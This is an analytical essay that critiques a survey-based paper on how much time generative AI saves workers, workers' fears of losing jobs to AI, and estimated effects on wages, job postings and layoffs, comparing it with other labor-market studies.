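Workers first select all the kinds of task for which they use AI. They then give the time for their most recent task with AI, but aren't asked which of the selected kinds it was. Suppose someone selects writing, persuasion and repairing, and their most recent task was a 30-minute email. If the authors counted those 30 minutes toward all three, the averages for different kinds of task would be similar even if every answer was accurate. This would also explain why AI appeared so good at repairs.

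Respondents also enter the time a task took with AI in minutes only, but the time it would have taken without AI in separate boxes for hours and minutes, which may prompt longer answers. The survey software flags anyone who reports that the task would have been faster without AI. The paper does not report what happened to the flagged answers. If the authors dropped them as mistakes, they also dropped the people whom AI had slowed down, and the average time saving would be too large.

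Even a careful worker could give a misleading answer about how much time AI saves. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, surveyed 349 technical workers and asked how much more value they were creating with AI, because asking about speed can give a different result. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken far longer to build by hand. Without AI, the researcher might never have built it, so some of the hours "saved" might never have been spent.

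A rough calculation shows how far the two-thirds figure is from other estimates. Saving two-thirds of the time means that one hour with AI does the work of three, so each hour of use saves two. Take 35 percent of workers using AI for five hours a week, and a 40-hour week:

0.35 × 5 × 2 = 3.5 hours saved per worker, and 3.5 / 40 = 8.75 percent

This calculation treats the median user's five hours as the average and assumes that the saving on people's latest task holds for all the time they spend with AI. A few very heavy users would push the true average above five hours and make the result larger.

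In the data series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, Bick, Blandin and Deming report savings of 2.16 percent of all work hours in the first quarter of 2026, up from 1.62 percent a year earlier. They ask people who used AI in the past week how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. The answers range from less than one hour to more than four, so the survey would undercount someone who saved ten hours, like the typical user in the calculation above. But this limit probably isn't the main reason the figure is low. If about 39 percent of workers used AI in a given week, savings of 2.2 percent come to a little over two hours per user, well below the top answer.

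With the same 35 percent and the same five hours, each hour of AI use needs to save only half an hour to produce a total of 2.2 percent. A task that takes an hour with AI would then have taken an hour and a half without it, a saving of one-third, which is closer to the experimental evidence. The Economist cites a trial in which ChatGPT cut the time for writing tasks by nearly 40 percent, and another in which AI made consultants 12 to 25 percent more productive. In the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity*, earlier data from the Bick survey imply that people are 33 percent more productive in each hour they use AI. Hartley's figure implies 200 percent, which is very likely much too high as an average over everything people do with AI at work.

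### What Hartley has said about productivity

Saved time adds to output only if people fill it with more work. The St. Louis Fed economists note that workers may spend the saved time on leisure on the job if their employers do not know about it. The Economist made a similar point in February 2026. It estimated that AI had added 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points to US productivity growth over the past year, and called even that "almost certainly too generous".

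The Mercatus Center lists an Economist article on the missing AI productivity boom under Hartley's "Expert Commentary", but he did not write it. The article is unsigned, as is usual at The Economist, and cites him as the source of one adoption estimate. Its skepticism about productivity is the magazine's view. Hartley does not seem to have published a column on AI, although he has written many on taxes, regulation and growth.

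His views therefore come from shorter remarks, which are cautious about the economy as a whole. At the Volcker Alliance event he said the overall effect on the labor market was still to be determined, and that "we're just in the early innings" of a long baseball game. In September 2026, in a thread quoted in Marginal Revolution's *More optimistic results on AI and job markets* (2026), he called adoption widespread and said that large-scale disruption of the labor market was not yet visible. He did not forecast productivity or growth on either occasion.

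He made stronger claims about individual workers. When an audience member at the event asked how governments could tell whether AI had improved their administrative work, Hartley cited the two-thirds figure and said that lower-income workers had the largest productivity gains. These workers are also among the least likely to use generative AI.

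## Testing fears of job loss against the labor market, 2025–2026

In the 2025 version of their paper, Hartley and his co-authors compared occupations before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They found no effect on job postings or employment, but reported "economically meaningful wage effects", with median annual wages rising significantly in the occupations most exposed to generative AI. Those increases might reflect some of the benefit of the time savings Hartley described at the Volcker Alliance event.

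The blogger behind Sex, Drugs and Economics found negative wage coefficients in the paper's tables. Higher values on the exposure measure meant more exposure, so a negative coefficient should mean that wages in exposed occupations had fallen relative to those in other occupations. "I must be missing something?" the blogger wrote. Either the text described the result backward or the tables had the wrong sign.

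The claim continued to circulate after that. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, a February 2026 brief from the International Center for Law & Economics, a policy research center that favors light regulation of AI, credits Hartley and his co-authors with finding small positive wage effects. The center's *The AI Jobs Panic Is Still Waiting on the Evidence*, published that May, repeats the finding and warns against sweeping new rules. It also describes the survey as covering nearly 36 percent of the US workforce, apparently mistaking the adoption rate for the sample size.

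The July 2026 version drops the claim and has no estimate of the effect on wages, only an appendix chart of pay averaged over 48 groups of occupations. The chart does not separate exposed occupations from the rest. Hartley and his colleagues do not say why they removed the estimate or which sign was right.

Other evidence gives the claim little support. In *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026) used official US wage data and the same exposure score that Hartley's team now uses. They found that, in knowledge-intensive industries, moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of exposure was associated with a 4.9 percent fall in wages by 2025 and no detectable change in employment. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked Danish surveys of chatbot use to administrative records and ruled out effects on earnings larger than 2 percent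 two years after ChatGPT's release. At least one study, by Johnston and Makridis and cited in the February brief, did find wage gains in more exposed sectors. But on present evidence, a relative fall in exposed workers' pay is at least as likely as a rise.

### What workers fear

Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2025) first posted the paper as *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. In 2026 they added "and Job Loss Fears" to the title and made those fears the main subject. The survey asks workers for the percent chance that they will lose their job to generative AI in the next two years. This perceived job-loss risk averages 20 percent overall, 25 percent among people who use generative AI at work and 18 percent among those who don't.

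Only the March 2026 wave included this question for both users and nonusers, so the survey can't show whether fear has grown among workers as a whole. The question was missing from the December 2024 wave and went only to users in the four waves in between. Even in March 2026, the questionnaire ended early for anyone who had never heard of generative AI, so the 20 percent figure excludes some of the people least likely to worry about it.

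Answers also varied widely around the average. Among non-users, 53 percent put their risk below 5 percent. Because the group's average was 18 percent, the other 47 percent must have averaged between 33 and 38 percent. Most non-users are close to certain that AI will not take their job, while a large minority are very worried or have little idea. Among users, 40 percent put the risk below 5 percent and 10 percent put it above 50 percent.

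A survey that measures worry instead of perceived probability gives a smaller number. In the Boston Fed's *Workers’ Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, the share of workers concerned about losing their job to AI rose from 5 percent at the end of 2024 to just over 10 percent a year later. The two results are compatible, since someone who puts the risk at 15 percent may not say they are concerned. However, "one in five" sounds more alarming than most workers' own answers.

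Perceived job-loss risk is 3.2 points higher for each extra ten hours a week that people use AI, even when Hartley and his co-authors compare people of similar age, sex, race and education in the same broad occupational group. They suggest this is because workers learn what AI can do by using it. That may be part of the explanation, but at this rate the median user's five hours a week would add only 1.6 points, much less than the seven-point gap between users and non-users. Employers who push their staff to use AI heavily may also be more likely to be planning job cuts.

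The authors found more support for their explanation in what people use AI for. They split users at the median level of fear and compared the tasks each half had selected.

| Task | Share of more fearful users | Share of less fearful users |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 33.9% | 48.5% |
| Learning strategies | 17.3% | 21.3% |
| Programming | 16.9% | 12.8% |
| Technology design | 18.9% | 12.9% |
| Speaking | 13.4% | 8.7% |
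| Equipment maintenance | 9.6% | 5.2% |

On their reading, people who use AI to draft text see it as an aid, while people who watch it write code see it doing the core of their job. The difference for writing is large, but the one for programming is only four points, and programmers do not seem unusually afraid. Software developers who use AI put their risk at 26.4 percent on average, barely above the figure for all users. Lawyers and judicial clerks, who use AI for writing more than almost anyone and for whom writing is surely a core task, put theirs at 10.9 percent. It is also hard to see why using AI for speaking or equipment maintenance would convince people that the technology could replace them.

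### One year or two

Hartley and his co-authors call these fears remarkably high because they rival the risk that workers see of losing their job for any reason at all. The comparison mixes two periods. In the New York Fed survey that they cite, workers in 2024 gave an average chance of 13 percent of losing their job over the next twelve months, while the AI question covers two years. If the risk is 13 percent each year and the years are independent, the chance of losing a job at least once in two years is

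1 − (1 − 0.13)² = 0.24

or 24 percent. The 20 percent for AI is then below the total, as it should be, though it would still make AI responsible for about four-fifths of all the job loss that workers expect. The true two-year figure is probably somewhat under 24 percent, because the same people tend to be at risk in both years.

Other parts of the paper give different numbers. The introduction puts workers' expected annual job loss at 16 to 18 percent. The main text cites a Census Bureau survey in which 16 percent of workers lost a job within a year. The conclusion, however, treats the survey's rate as covering two years and states that the fear of AI slightly exceeds it. At 16 percent a year, the two-year risk would be about 29 percent, well above 20 percent.

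The fears are still not small, but the four-fifths figure is a rough indication at best. The two surveys took place about two years apart, and people may give higher answers to a question that names one specific threat than to a general question about job loss.

### Comparing occupations before and after ChatGPT

To test whether AI is causing job losses, the authors need to separate its effect from the effects of other changes since 2022, including a sharp rise in interest rates. They use difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in a more affected group with the change in a less affected one, so anything that affects all occupations equally cancels out.

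They start from an exposure score that Tyna Eloundou and three co-authors published in 2024, and average it over groups of similar occupations. They exclude groups with fewer than 20 respondents in their own survey, which leaves 85. The score measures the extent to which a language model and some additional software could cut the time needed for an occupation's tasks by at least half without lowering quality. It does not depend on which companies later chose to adopt AI.

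A score of 0.5 means little by itself, so they convert each score into predicted adoption, the adoption rate expected for an occupation with that score. Across the 85 groups, the adoption rate is about 3.4 percentage points higher for each additional 0.1 in score. They use predicted rather than actual adoption because companies in trouble may push their workers to use AI to do more with fewer people. Job losses in those companies would then look like an effect of AI when they were part of the reason for adopting it.

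The equation is

yₒₜ = αₒ + δₜ + β (Dₒ × Postₜ) + εₒₜ

yₒₜ is an outcome, such as the logarithm of job postings, for occupation o in month t. The term αₒ accounts for lasting differences between occupations, and δₜ accounts for changes common to all occupations in a given month. Dₒ is the occupation's exposure score or predicted adoption. Postₜ is 0 up to November 2022 and 1 afterwards, and εₒₜ is the unexplained remainder. The coefficient β measures how much more the outcome changed after ChatGPT's release in occupations with a higher D. For example, if postings fell by 10 percent in an occupation with predicted adoption of 45 percent and by 7 percent in one with 35 percent, β would capture differences like that gap of three percentage points.

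Predicted adoption is the exposure score in different units, so using it cannot change whether a result is statistically significant. The survey only sets the scale here, and that scale is uncertain. Using the slope of 0.55 that the authors found across broader occupational groups, instead of 0.34, would make every effect per ten points of adoption about 40 percent smaller.

The results depend on the parallel trends assumption that, without ChatGPT, occupations at every level of exposure would have followed the same path. Researchers cannot observe that path, but they can check whether the occupations were moving together before ChatGPT. Hartley and his co-authors use an event study to check this for layoffs and see no sign of earlier divergence, but they show no such check for job postings.

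### Postings and layoffs

The postings come from Lightcast, which collects online job advertisements. The layoff data come from the Current Population Survey, which interviews the same people in consecutive months. Layoffs are measured by the number of people who go from having a job to being unemployed or leaving the labor force. The table gives the estimates for each ten points of predicted adoption, with 95 percent intervals calculated from the standard errors.

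| Outcome | Best estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job postings | −2.7% | 2.7 | −8% to +3% |
| Monthly moves into unemployment | +0.14 points | 0.12 | −0.10 to +0.37 |
| Monthly moves out of the labor force | +0.03 points | 0.07 | −0.11 to +0.17 |

None of these is statistically distinguishable from zero. The paper concludes that workers' fears "are not borne out" and that its results rule out anything close to the displacement people worry about.

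That claim is too strong for layoffs, because these data can't exclude an increase among exposed workers that many people would call substantial displacement. About 1.1 percent of workers move from a job into unemployment each month, so an increase of 0.37 percentage points would raise the rate by a third. The best estimate is an increase of about an eighth.

Difference-in-differences measures only how more exposed occupations have fared relative to less exposed ones, so its results should be compared with the gap in fear between the two groups, not with the 20 percent average. Workers in more exposed occupations put their risk at 21 percent, and those in less exposed ones at 16 percent. That five-point gap over two years is about 0.2 points a month. If the groups differ by about ten points in predicted adoption, 0.2 points a month is well inside the interval for moves into unemployment.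 The results are as compatible with workers being right about the difference as with AI having had no effect.

Timing is an even bigger problem. Workers surveyed in March 2026 were predicting what would happen by March 2028, but the layoff data end in November 2025 and the postings data in February 2025, so neither can show whether the predictions were right. Hartley and his co-authors acknowledge at the end of the paper that they can't tell whether workers are correctly foreseeing job losses or misreading their own experience. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a review of the wider evidence for the Federal Reserve Board, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judged that the effects on the labor market so far were small and mixed, and that most of the transition was probably still to come.

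The result for postings is very different in one of the paper's own checks. When the authors replace the exposure score with one from the AI company Anthropic, postings fall by 11 percent for each ten points of predicted adoption, and the result is significant at the 1 percent level. They report this in the results section, yet they write in the introduction and conclusion that the findings hold with an alternative exposure measure, which is true for layoffs but not for postings.

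They discount the exception because Anthropic's score is based on how people actually use AI, and use may be highest where companies were already cutting back. This is a fair objection, and they avoided actual adoption rates for the same reason. However, a score based on use may also better identify where AI is doing people's work, in which case the 11 percent would be closer to the truth.

Earlier data help decide between these readings. In *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), New York Fed economists combined Lightcast postings going back to 2018 with Anthropic's AI exposure score. Postings fell in exposed occupations relative to others, but the decline began before ChatGPT's release and did not speed up afterwards. The gap stopped widening after 2023. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* describes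 work by Iscenko and Millet that also dates the decline to before the release and links it to rising interest rates.

Hartley and his co-authors are probably right not to blame AI for the whole 11 percent. But the same evidence weakens their main postings estimate, because it suggests that exposed and unexposed occupations were already on different trends. If so, an estimate near zero is no more reliable than a large one. The New York Fed's finding that the gap had leveled off is a better reason to doubt that AI was steadily destroying vacancies, and it covers most of the year missing from Hartley's postings data.

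### Workers aged 22 to 25

Averages over whole occupations can hide losses among particular workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for such losses in records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month up to June 2026. Like Hartley's team, they found no economy-wide displacement. Employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 percent after November 2022, compared with 6 percent overall.

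Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment in the two most exposed fifths of occupations fell by about 11 percent between 2022 and June 2026, while in the other three fifths it rose by about 10 percent. This left young workers' employment in the exposed occupations 19 percent below where it would have been had it kept pace with the rest, compared with a shortfall of 15 percent in July 2025. More experienced workers had no comparable gap.

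This does not contradict Hartley's layoff results. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found that the gap came mostly from companies hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving or losing their jobs. Hartley's layoff measure tracks people who already have a job, so it leaves out graduates who never get one. His postings measure could in principle show weaker hiring, but it combines vacancies for all ages. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues also note that employers may now be advertising more jobs with less intention of filling them.

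It is harder to reconcile with the New York Fed's data on job postings. Liberty Street Economics found that postings for junior and senior positions within exposed occupations had moved roughly in parallel. If AI were mainly replacing beginners, junior postings should have fallen further than senior ones. Perhaps companies still advertise junior jobs but give more of them to experienced applicants, though neither study tests this.

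Brynjolfsson and his co-authors do not present the 19 percent as an effect of AI. Some of the divergence between occupations began before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic, and the gap shrinks when they account for how much education each occupation requires. It is also smaller in national surveys than in ADP's data, which overrepresent large companies and exposed occupations. Other findings suggest AI played a role. The gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and it persists when technology companies and computer occupations are excluded. The declines are also concentrated in jobs where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, while employment has been flat or rising in jobs where they mostly use it to complement their own work.
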